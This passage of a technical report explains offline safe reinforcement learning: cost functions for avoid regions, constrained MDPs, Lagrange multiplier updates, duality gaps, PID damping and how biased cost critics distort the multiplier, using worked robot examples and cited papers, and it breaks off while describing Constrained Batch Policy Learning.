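# Offline safe reinforcement learning: cost functions, Lagrange multipliers, and policies tied to fixed goals and avoid regions

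## What is offline safe reinforcement learning, and what does a cost function express?

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision rule from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The rule should earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, the cost, under a limit that a person has set. "Offline" refers to the fixed data, and "safe" refers to the cost and its limit. Methods are usually tested in simulations, such as robots that must reach a target without crossing dangerous patches of floor, or cars in traffic.

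### Learning a policy from recorded data

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a sequence of steps. At each step an agent, such as a small wheeled robot, is in a state, which covers its position, speed and sensor readings. The agent takes an action, such as a motor command, then enters a new state and receives a number called the reward, which might be the distance it has just gained towards a target. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the action, or the probability of each action a, in each state s. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions.

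The aim is a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Many formulations discount later rewards, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Most such problems involve chance, so the objective is the expected return, the average over the trajectories the policy could produce. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process, or MDP.

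Many algorithms also learn a critic, a function Q(s, a) that predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the recursion for Q: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next action in the next state. Training adjusts the critic until the two sides roughly agree on the recorded steps. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted returns.

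Ordinary reinforcement learning is trial and error. The agent acts, records what happened, improves its policy and acts again. Levine and colleagues point out that this loop is expensive in robotics and education, dangerous in driving, and both in healthcare. Ray, Achiam and Amodei stress in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that learns by trying things will sometimes try harmful ones. That hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters on a road, and not every task has a good simulator.

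Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a dataset collected beforehand, and the policy does not act in the environment until training is finished. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. It is often unknown, and often a mixture of several policies. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) contrast this setting with online learning, where the agent gathers its own data, and with access to a simulator that can be queried for any state and action. "Off-policy" methods can also learn from another policy's data, but they usually keep collecting more. "Batch" reinforcement learning sometimes means the offline setting and sometimes means learning in rounds, with fresh data in each. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore uses "offline" only for learning from a fixed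 dataset with no further collection, and this report does the same.

In offline safe reinforcement learning, each record contains the state, the action, the next state, the reward and the cost. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider logs such as those from self-driving cars, where some recorded attempts end in high-speed collisions. The public datasets, however, come from simulation. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, released more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. They trained several existing safe-learning algorithms under different cost limits, then removed many of the near-duplicate trajectories. The recorded behaviour in most published experiments therefore comes from other algorithms, not from people or working machines.

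In offline training, unlike online training, the agent cannot do harm while it is learning, so safety concerns only the finished policy. But the algorithm also cannot try actions to check its estimates, which can be badly wrong for out-of-distribution actions, those that rarely or never appear in the dataset for a given state.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It is an MDP with two additions: a cost function c, which attaches a number to each step, and a cost limit κ. Write R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory τ and C(τ) for its total cost. The problem, in the form that Liu and colleagues use, is then

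maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where E stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces. A policy that keeps within the limit is feasible, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest expected return. A CMDP may have several cost functions, each with its own limit. The limit goes by other letters elsewhere (l, d and ξ are all common) and by other names, such as threshold or budget.

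In the offline setting, the algorithm may use only the dataset, a restriction that does not appear in the two lines above. Many methods also require the policy to stay close to the behaviour policy. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) writes this condition as D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε, where D measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the behaviour policy π_β.

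Cost accumulates just as reward does, so the same methods can predict both. Xu and colleagues describe fitting two critics to the same records with the same recursion, one to predict future reward and the other to predict future cost. This convenience is one reason the average-cost form is popular. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives another reason, which is that a weighted sum of reward and cost behaves like a single reward, a property the Lagrange multiplier method depends on.

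### An avoid region written as a cost

Suppose a robot has to stay out of a circular patch of floor. Researchers usually set the cost c to 1 on every step the robot spends inside the circle and 0 on every other step. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments described by Ray and colleagues, has circles like this called "hazards". They have no physical presence, so a robot can drive through them, and each step inside one has a cost of 1 by default. Some authors first define a violation function h(s) that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) then defines the cost as 1 where h(s) > 0 and 0 elsewhere. For the circle, h could be the radius minus the robot's distance from the centre.

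Now take one trajectory of 50 steps. The robot drives for 20 steps, clips the circle on steps 21, 22 and 23, and spends the remaining 27 steps on its way to the target. The cost entries are twenty zeros, three ones and twenty-seven zeros, and the total is 3. With κ = 5 the trajectory is within the limit, with 2 to spare. Liu and colleagues report results as normalised cost, the measured cost divided by the limit, which here is 3/5 = 0.6; anything above 1 means a broken limit. (The limit applies to the policy's average, so one trajectory at 3 does not prove the policy feasible.)

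A cost of this 0-or-1 kind can be read as a frequency. The robot was inside the region for 6% of its steps, and κ = 5 over 50 steps allows 10%. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) recommend such costs in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* because a designer can choose a percentage without first running experiments to find the typical range of costs.

Liu and colleagues add up undiscounted costs over an episode (one complete run of the task), but Xu and colleagues discount cost as they discount reward. At γ = 0.99, the same three steps then contribute about 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, a total of 2.43, and the same crossing would contribute less if it came later. A robot that stays in the circle forever accumulates a discounted cost of 100. So κ = 5 is a different requirement under the two conventions, and limits from different papers are not directly comparable.

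The number 3 also leaves a good deal out. It gives no location for the circle and no radius. Ten metres from the edge and one centimetre from the edge both cost 0, and the centre costs the same as the rim, although h would have kept these apart. Nor does it give the reason: the patch might be wet paint or a stairwell. In their experiments Ray and colleagues went further and folded every kind of unsafe event into one signal, with a cost of 1 for any unsafe interaction "regardless of source". Safety Gym also has fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins, and a 1 in the combined signal could come from any of them. (The software can report a separate cost for each kind.)

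With enough records that include states, plotting the steps with a cost of 1 could give a rough outline of the avoid region, but only where the recorded trajectories went. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* addresses the extreme case of a dataset with no unsafe steps. Every recorded cost is then zero, which is consistent with many different regions, so the method needs a separate description of the constraint.

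### Why the cost stays out of the reward

A simpler scheme would subtract a penalty from the reward for each step the robot spends in the circle and then run ordinary reinforcement learning. If the penalty is too small, the robot drives through the circle whenever that saves time, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing useful. Ray and colleagues observe that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training, so the designer has to guess a value, train the robot and check how it behaves.

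Roy and colleagues measured how much harder it gets to guess penalty weights as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three further requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination. With the marker requirement alone, all seven agents met it, and many also did well at the main task. Adding the lava requirement made 49 combinations, two of which gave a good policy that met both requirements. With all three requirements there were 343 combinations, and none gave a good policy that met them all. Seven values per weight is a coarse grid, and Roy and colleagues grant that expertise or a better search method would make finding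 the weights easier.

A fixed weight has a deeper problem than the effort of searching for it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that it sets an exchange rate between the objective and the constraint, whereas the requirement was a level. Sometimes no exchange rate produces that level. Suppose a robot in a CMDP can take a shortcut through the circle, with return 10 and cost 10, or a detour, with return 6 and cost 0. With a cost limit of κ = 5, the best feasible policy takes each route half the time, for an average return of 8 and an average cost of 5. (Roy and colleagues note that optimal policies in a CMDP may have to be random, which is never necessary in a plain MDP.) If we replace the limit with a penalty w on each unit of cost, the shortcut is worth 10 − 10w and the detour 6. Below w = 0.4, the robot always takes the shortcut and breaks the limit. Above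 0.4, it always takes the detour and gives up 2 points of average return that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 0.4, the two routes tie, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the even split to any other mixture.

With a separate cost and an explicit limit, nobody has to guess the penalty weight, because an algorithm can adjust it during training until the limit holds. This adjustable weight is the Lagrange multiplier. The limit is also easier to audit. Ramirez and colleagues argue that raising a stated limit is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. They still consider a penalty suitable for a soft preference or for one aim among several. They also concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data, which is a concern for offline learning.

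Somebody still has to write the cost function, and critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that it only moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that costs can be learned from human judgements, just as rewards can. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since "do not hit a person" applies whatever the robot is building.

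### Average and state-wise constraints

The coin-tossing robot is optimal even though half of its journeys go straight through the avoid region, because a limit on average cost permits this. Suppose a policy runs for ten episodes of 50 steps each. Nine episodes have a cost of 0, and one has a cost of 50 because the robot spends every step inside the region. The average cost is 50/10 = 5, so the policy satisfies the limit κ = 5.

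A state-wise constraint has to hold at every step, so safe behaviour at other steps can't make up for a violation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as h(x_t) ≤ 0 for all t ≥ 0, where x_t is the state at step t. Xu and colleagues call state-wise constraints hard and average constraints soft. Wachi and colleagues catalogue several intermediate forms. The table applies four constraint forms to three policies, each with 50-step episodes.

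| Requirement | Nine episodes in ten at cost 0, one at cost 50 | Every episode at cost 5 | Every episode at cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost at most 5 | met | met | met |
| Total cost at most 5 in every episode | broken | met | met |
| Chance of ever entering the region at most 10% | met | broken | met |
| Cost 0 at every step | broken | broken | met |

The average limit does not distinguish between the first two policies, but most people would strongly prefer one of them, depending on the harm. Five steps in the region every time is tolerable if it is a puddle that wears out the wheels a little, but if it is a stairwell, entering once is as bad as staying. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue that many critical real constraints are like the stairwell. Their examples are that a car must not collide and that a robot may let go of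 a glass only above a stable surface. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) makes the corresponding formal point that reducing expected violation guarantees low expected violation, but not zero violation at each step.

A tight enough average limit gives some protection. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of ever entering the region cannot exceed the expected number of steps inside it. An average limit of 0.1 therefore caps the chance of entry at 10%, while a limit of 5 implies nothing about it. If costs are never negative, the two kinds of constraint coincide at κ = 0, because the average can be zero only if every step has zero cost. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* requires a total cost of zero. Xu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement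 Learning* (2025) use the average form, so "safe" in this literature often means only that a policy's mean cost was below κ.

### Goals as inputs

So far the robot's target has been part of the reward, and the trained policy heads only for that target. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a|s, g), takes the goal g as an additional input, so one policy can drive to the loading dock or the charging station depending on what the user enters. Training one requires examples of many goals, which hindsight relabelling can create from existing recordings. Suppose a recorded robot set out for the loading dock but ended up at the charging station. The trajectory earns no reward as an attempt at the dock. Hindsight relabelling adds a copy with the goal changed to "charging station" and recomputes the reward, so the copy becomes a successful example. The copy is valid because the same motor command from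 the same spot would have moved the robot in the same way whatever its target. The method needs a reward that a program can recompute for any goal, such as 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. It suits fixed datasets because a trajectory passes through many states, and each can serve as the goal for the steps that led to it.

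## How does a Lagrange multiplier enforce a cost limit?

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the adjustable penalty weight on cost. During training, the algorithm raises λ when the policy's cost is above the limit κ and lowers it when the cost is below the limit.

### The Lagrangian and the max-min problem

Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian is

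L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − κ), with λ ≥ 0.

The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. Now imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down forever by raising λ. If the policy keeps within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_R(π). A policy that maximises L against this opponent therefore solves the original constrained problem, which we can write as

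max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

In this order the problem is no easier than before. The opponent's exact answer jumps between zero and the largest value allowed, which Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Algorithms instead swap the order. They fix λ, find the best policy for it, then look for the λ that makes the resulting value smallest. With λ fixed, λκ is a constant, so the agent only has to maximise the total of r − λc, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward.

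The best value of L for a given λ is the dual function, d(λ). It can never be lower than P*, the reward of the best feasible policy, because a feasible policy makes the bracket zero or negative and so scores at least its own reward in L. The smallest d(λ) is thus the tightest upper bound on P* that this method can give. Finding it is a convex problem: each policy contributes a straight line in λ, and d is the upper edge of all those lines. The slope of d at λ is κ − J_C(π), where π is the best policy for that λ. A step of size η downhill, with λ kept from going negative, is

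λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − κ)).

This is usually called dual ascent, a name that comes from minimisation problems. Here λ moves down the dual function, so some papers call it dual descent. Updating λ requires only an estimate of the policy's cost. Most implementations alternate between improving the policy a little and adjusting λ a little, rather than finding the best policy for each λ. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the convergence proofs for this scheme need λ to change more slowly than the policy, so training may pass through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

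### Two routes and one multiplier

Suppose a robot can reach its target by a short route with reward 10 and cost 4, or by a long route with reward 6 and cost 0. The cost limit κ is 1. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 4p. The limit allows p up to 1/4, so the best policy takes the short route a quarter of the time and has an expected reward of 7.

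The Lagrangian is

L = 6 + 4p − λ(4p − 1) = 6 + λ + 4p(1 − λ).

When λ is below 1, the best choice is p = 1, which gives d(λ) = 10 − 3λ. When λ is above 1, the best choice is p = 0, which gives d(λ) = 6 + λ. The two lines meet at λ* = 1, where d equals the best feasible reward, 7. At λ*, L does not depend on p, because both routes have a penalised reward of 6.

Now run the update with η = 0.4 and λ starting at 0, and let the robot pick the better route each time.

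| λ | Short route, 10 − 4λ | Long route | Robot takes | Cost minus limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | short | +3 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | long | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 6 | short | +3 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 6 | long | −1 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 3.6 | 6 | long | −1 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | long | −1 | 0.8 |

From here λ repeats 0.8, 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 forever. In each cycle the robot takes the short route once and the long route three times, so its average cost is 1 and its average reward is 7, the same as in the best mixture. But an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that either has four times the allowed cost or earns one point less reward than the mixture. Averaging the multiplier does not help, because its mean over the cycle is 1.4 and a robot trained with λ = 1.4 always takes the long route.

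A smaller step doesn't stop the oscillation. With η = 0.03, λ settles into the cycle 0.99, 1.08, 1.05, 1.02, which is much closer to 1, but the robot still alternates between one short trip and three long ones. λ also takes longer to reach this cycle, because the first twelve policies all use the short route.

The right step size also depends on the units of reward. If every reward is ten times larger, λ* becomes 10, and with η = 0.4 the robot takes the short route nine times before λ first exceeds 10. The useful scale of the multiplier also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest fixed multiplier, among the values tested, up to which the average return stayed above 75% of the return with no penalty. It was 1 in the DarkRoom task, 10 in a simulated car task and 30 in a simulated point-robot task.

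### Why the duality gap is zero

The duality gap is the difference between the smallest d(λ) and P*. It is zero in the two-route example, where both are 7. A zero gap is normal for convex problems, but reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average their returns. For example, if an agent must choose "go" at two successive doors to earn a reward of 1, a policy that always goes earns 1 and a policy that always stops earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that goes with probability 1/2 at each door, and its expected return is 1/4 rather than 1/2.

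*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The discounted return is then the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the discounted cost has the same form. The set of occupancy measures is also convex, which means that any mixture of two policies' measures is itself the measure of some policy. For the two doors, an even mixture belongs to the policy that goes with probability 1/2 at the first door and always goes at the second, and this policy has a return of 1/2, as it should.

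The constrained problem is therefore a linear program in ρ, so the best achievable reward plotted against the cost limit κ is a concave curve, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never rises above it. For the two routes, the best achievable reward is 6 + κ until κ reaches 4, then stays at 10. The multiplier λ* is the slope of this curve at the chosen limit, which is the extra reward per additional unit of permitted cost.

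Paternain and colleagues' theorem requires rewards and costs to be bounded. It also requires Slater's condition, which means that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The long route satisfies Slater's condition here because its cost is 0 and the limit is 1.

They also tested the result in a grid world with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best path exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they instead took a single gradient step on the policy, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases.

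### When the gap opens

The argument depends on being able to mix policies. Suppose the two-route robot must use a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action in the same state. Its only feasible choice is the long route, with reward 6. The smallest d(λ) is still 7, so the gap is at least 1 for every λ.

This matters in practice because engineers often prefer robots that don't choose actions at random. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) note that in problems with finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies can be worse than random ones, and finding the best deterministic policy is computationally hard (NP-complete). But they prove that the gap returns to zero in continuous spaces if the starting state and every transition are noisy enough that no single state ever has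 positive probability. The noise then provides the randomness that the policy lacks. For example, if the robot's starting position varies continuously along a line, a fixed rule can send it down the short route from a quarter of the starting points and down the long route from the rest.

Neural networks also restrict the policy, because they can't represent every possible one. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy to within ε in every state, the smallest dual value falls short of P* by at most an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ). In their grid world, forcing the agent to treat neighbouring cells as one made the gap larger, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy. They acknowledge that common networks don't meet the condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, sometimes with its variance.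 For example, a single bell curve over steering angles cannot represent a policy that takes one road a quarter of the time and another road the rest of the time, because it would sometimes steer onto the ground between them.

In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the designer knows the transition probabilities only to within a range, and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that such problems can have a positive duality gap. Their counterexample has two states. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in the first state and must keep its discounted visits to the second above a threshold. An attempt to move to the other state succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. The worst case for the reward is 75%,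 because the agent then leaves the rewarding state most often, but the worst case for the visits is 25%. Because the two calculations use different transition probabilities, a single occupancy measure no longer describes the policy, and the linear program no longer applies.

With γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, the formulas from Ma and colleagues give a best feasible reward of about 1.727 and a dual value of about 1.755. (The paper's own illustration uses a threshold of 1, which no policy in the example can reach because the maximum is about 0.22.) The gap is small, but it means strong duality is not guaranteed in general. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms that use multipliers may still converge despite a positive gap. They also note that other researchers have proved strong duality for robust problems with a different set of allowed policies.

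### Damping the oscillation

The robot in the table jumps to the best route after every update. A neural network changes more gradually, which produces a different kind of oscillation. Stooke and colleagues show an example in Safety Gym where cost and the multiplier λ rise and fall throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step. This happens because the update rule raises λ as long as cost is above the limit κ, so λ peaks when cost has come back down to κ. With λ at its peak, cost keeps falling well below the limit. λ then drops, and it is at its lowest when cost rises back through κ.

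In the two-route example this can be worked out exactly. Let the robot adjust p by following the slope of L, so that p changes at the rate 4(1 − λ), while λ changes at the rate α(4p − 1), where α is its learning rate. Combining the two, and ignoring the limits at p = 0 and p = 1, gives

p″ + 4α(4p − 1) = 0,

where p″ is the acceleration of p. This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The probability p swings around 1/4 and never settles.

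Stooke and colleagues borrow a remedy from control engineering. The standard update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. A PID controller combines this integral term with a proportional term, which depends on the present violation, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast cost is changing. Their rule is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current excess J_C − κ. I is the running sum of excesses, with a floor at zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell, so this term resists rising costs without slowing a decline. The designer chooses the three K values, and setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the ordinary update.

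Adding a proportional term of strength β to the two-route example changes the equation to

p″ + 16βp′ + 4α(4p − 1) = 0,

where p′ is the speed of p. The new term acts as friction, and p settles at 1/4 with λ at 1. Gradual learning is essential here. If the robot always jumps to the best route for the current λ, every value other than 1 produces a pure route, and no controller can hold the mixture.

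Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on simulated robots in Safety Gym. On a difficult task for a four-legged robot, with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, the ordinary update made the cost oscillate, and adding a proportional term damped the oscillation. A much faster integral update also removed the oscillation, but it lowered the return, apparently because λ swung between extremes from one update to the next. The derivative term prevented cost from overshooting the limit early in training. For stability, they also divided the policy's objective by 1 + λ, which stops a large multiplier from causing huge steps, and rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, which makes training nearly independent of the units of reward. With this rescaling, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10 produced almost the same learning curves.

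Other researchers have had less success with the PID controller. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, mean safety cost during training was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 without, but the worst 1% of results were 83 or higher with PID and 64 or higher without. *CSPO* (2026) lists the extra settings as a drawback of PID. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, with both PID and the ordinary update as special cases. Its evidence comes from simulation. PID control has a sound explanation and good results on the tasks where Stooke and colleagues tuned it, but it may not help as much on a new task.

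### Making the multiplier part of the state

A steadier λ does not help if no fixed λ identifies the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. Choosing between the two available moves by a fair coin toss at each step solves the problem. But under nearly every fixed choice of the weights λ, the agent either stays in one region permanently or neglects at least one of the two. The exception is a weight of 1 on each region, which gives every policy the same score and so does not identify which one to pick.

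This is compatible with a zero duality gap. Strong duality means that the two problems have the same optimal value and that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this to be common, since the Lagrangian always has a deterministic maximiser, even when the best feasible policy has to be random.

Their remedy is to keep the cycle and run it after training. The policy becomes π(a|s, λ), with the current multiplier as an extra input. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and learns the best behaviour for each, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. During use, the agent repeatedly acts for a fixed number of steps, measures what it has accumulated and updates λ by the usual rule, so λ keeps a record of how far past behaviour has gone over the limit. In the two-route example,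 training would produce the rule "take the short route if λ is below 1 and the long route if it is above". With η = 0.4, the agent then repeats a pattern of one short trip followed by three long ones, with average cost 1 and average reward 7.

A long enough run satisfies every constraint on average with probability one, and its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. This guarantee requires a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and cost measurements that are right on average. In a simulated task that required spending at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time in four regions, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four minimums.

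Continuing to train the policy during use would also give the right average, but with larger temporary violations. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried this on the three-place problem, one multiplier crossed its critical value about 8,000 updates before the policy switched, because the agent had to relearn the behaviour each time. One could instead store every policy from training and draw one at random for each journey. That works for the two-route robot, which needs only four policies, but storing a long sequence of neural networks is impractical, and averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour.

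Rozada and colleagues add small quadratic terms in λ and in the size of the action to the Lagrangian, which makes the latest policy itself converge. These terms shift the solution slightly, by an amount that depends on their size, and the proof needs a concavity assumption about the value of actions.

All of these remedies still constrain only the average cost. A robot whose policy receives the multiplier as an input still takes the short route on one journey in four, and each of those journeys has a cost of four times the limit.

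### Why a limit of zero strains the method

For a hazard the robot must never enter, like the stairwell, the natural limit is κ = 0. Costs are never negative, so no policy can have a cost below this limit, and Slater's condition fails. The zero-gap theorem and the guarantee for the augmented policy then no longer apply.

One problem is that the multiplier may have to be very large. Suppose some policy's cost is below the limit by a slack of ξ. Its score in the Lagrangian at λ* is its reward plus λ*ξ, which cannot exceed P*, so λ* is at most P* minus that reward, divided by ξ. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rozada and colleagues give the bound as 1/((1 − γ)ξ). At γ = 0.99, this is 100 for a slack of 1 and 10,000 for a slack of 0.01, and with no slack there is no bound. A small multiplier can still be enough, as in the two-route example with κ = 0, where any λ of 1 or more works. But if the best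 reward grew with the square root of the permitted cost, its slope at zero would be infinite, and no finite multiplier would keep the agent at zero cost.

The update rule has a more practical defect. With κ = 0 it becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_C, so λ can never decrease. This is harmless in the noiseless two-route example, where λ rises from 0 to 1.6, the robot switches to the long route, and λ stays at 1.6. But if the robot occasionally slips on the long route, for an average cost of 0.01, then with η = 0.4, λ gains 0.004 per update, or 40 over 10,000 updates. By then, under Stooke and colleagues' rescaling, the reward has about 2% of the weight in the policy's objective. If training continues, the robot eventually does best by not setting out at all, which is, strictly speaking, the correct solution for a limit of zero. A mistaken cost reading raises λ just as permanently as a real one. A cap on λ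 stops the growth, but once λ reaches the cap, it is a fixed penalty again.

Some methods for state-wise constraints use a neural network to learn a separate multiplier for each state, so that the penalty can be high at the stairwell and low elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* describes how this worsens oscillation. The network tends to spread high penalties from hazards to safe states nearby. As the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the network is also trained on fewer examples of it and can lose the penalty there while the hazard remains. The paper's remedy builds on the augmented Lagrangian, an older technique that adds a penalty on the square of the violation. Stooke and colleagues note that such a penalty has a damping effect similar to that of the proportional term.

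## How is the multiplier method run on a fixed dataset, and where does it fail?

To update the multiplier λ, the algorithm needs the expected cost of the current policy. An online algorithm can run the policy for a few episodes and average the cost, but an offline one has to estimate it from trajectories that other policies produced, which is called off-policy evaluation. Most failures of the multiplier method on fixed datasets start with errors in this estimate.

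### Distribution shift and the cost critic

Training changes the policy, so it visits states and takes actions in different proportions from those in the dataset. This mismatch, called distribution shift, harms a critic because each training target includes the critic's own prediction for the next action, which the new policy chooses. If the dataset has no example of that action, the prediction is a guess. Any error in the guess enters the targets for earlier steps and remains, because no new data is collected to correct it.

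The algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, so it also favours actions outside the dataset whose cost the critic underestimates. A common precaution against overestimating reward is to train two critics and use the lower prediction. Xu and colleagues do not do this for cost, because the lower of two cost predictions would tend to be an underestimate.

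An error in predicted cost can do more damage than the same error in predicted reward. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) point out in *COptiDICE* that reward predictions may only need to rank actions correctly, whereas the constraint uses the predicted cost itself. If the reward critic adds 3 to every prediction, the policy does not change. The same error in the cost critic also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but the algorithm compares the inflated prediction with the limit κ and may raise λ when it should lower it.

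### What a wrong estimate does to the multiplier

In the earlier two-route robot example, the short route has reward 10 and cost 4, the long route has reward 6 and cost 0, and κ = 1. If the cost critic predicts a cost of 1 for the short route instead of 4, the estimated excess is 1 − 1 = 0. λ then stays at its starting value of 0, and the robot takes the short route every time, at a real cost four times the limit.

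Smaller errors have smaller effects of the same kind. For each of four predictions of the short route's cost, the table shows the mixture that satisfies the limit according to the critic.

| Predicted cost of short route | Share of short trips | Predicted average cost | Real average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 (correct) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
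| 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The predicted average cost is 1 in every row, so an engineer cannot tell the rows apart from the training log. Predicting half the true cost doubles the real cost, while predicting twice the true cost loses only half a point of reward, which is a reason to prefer overestimates.

Overestimating costs does serious harm once it puts every policy above the limit. Suppose the critic adds 1.5 to both routes, so the short route appears to cost 5.5 and the long route 1.5. With a step size of 0.4, the first update raises λ from 0 to 1.8, and the robot switches to the long route. But that route also appears to break the limit, so each further update adds 0.2. After 100 updates λ is 21.6, and a difference of 0.05 in predicted cost outweighs a full point of reward. If the long route had two versions, with rewards 6 and 5, the robot would choose between them almost entirely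 by small errors in the cost critic. The previous section showed λ growing like this when the limit is zero, but a biased critic can cause it at any limit.

Xu and colleagues trained a critic to overestimate the cost of out-of-distribution actions, but the overestimates tended to spread to nearby actions that were in the data. In preliminary experiments, the usual multiplier update did not work well with this critic, so their algorithm, CPQ, uses no multiplier on cost.

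### Constrained Batch Policy Learning

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, treat the offline problem as a repeated game. The policy player chooses a policy to maximize the Lagrangian, and the multiplier player chooses multipliers to minimize it. Each round of their algorithm, Constrained Batch Policy Learning, goes as follows.

1. **Train a policy for the current λ.** The algorithm uses fitted Q iteration, which turns reinforcement learning into a series of regressions. For every record it computes the target r − λc + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the possible next actions. It fits a new Q to these targets and repeats. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q in each state.
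2. **Evaluate that policy.** Fitted Q evaluation runs the same regressions, but replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the new policy would take in s′. One run with r in the target estimates the policy's reward, and another with c estimates its cost.
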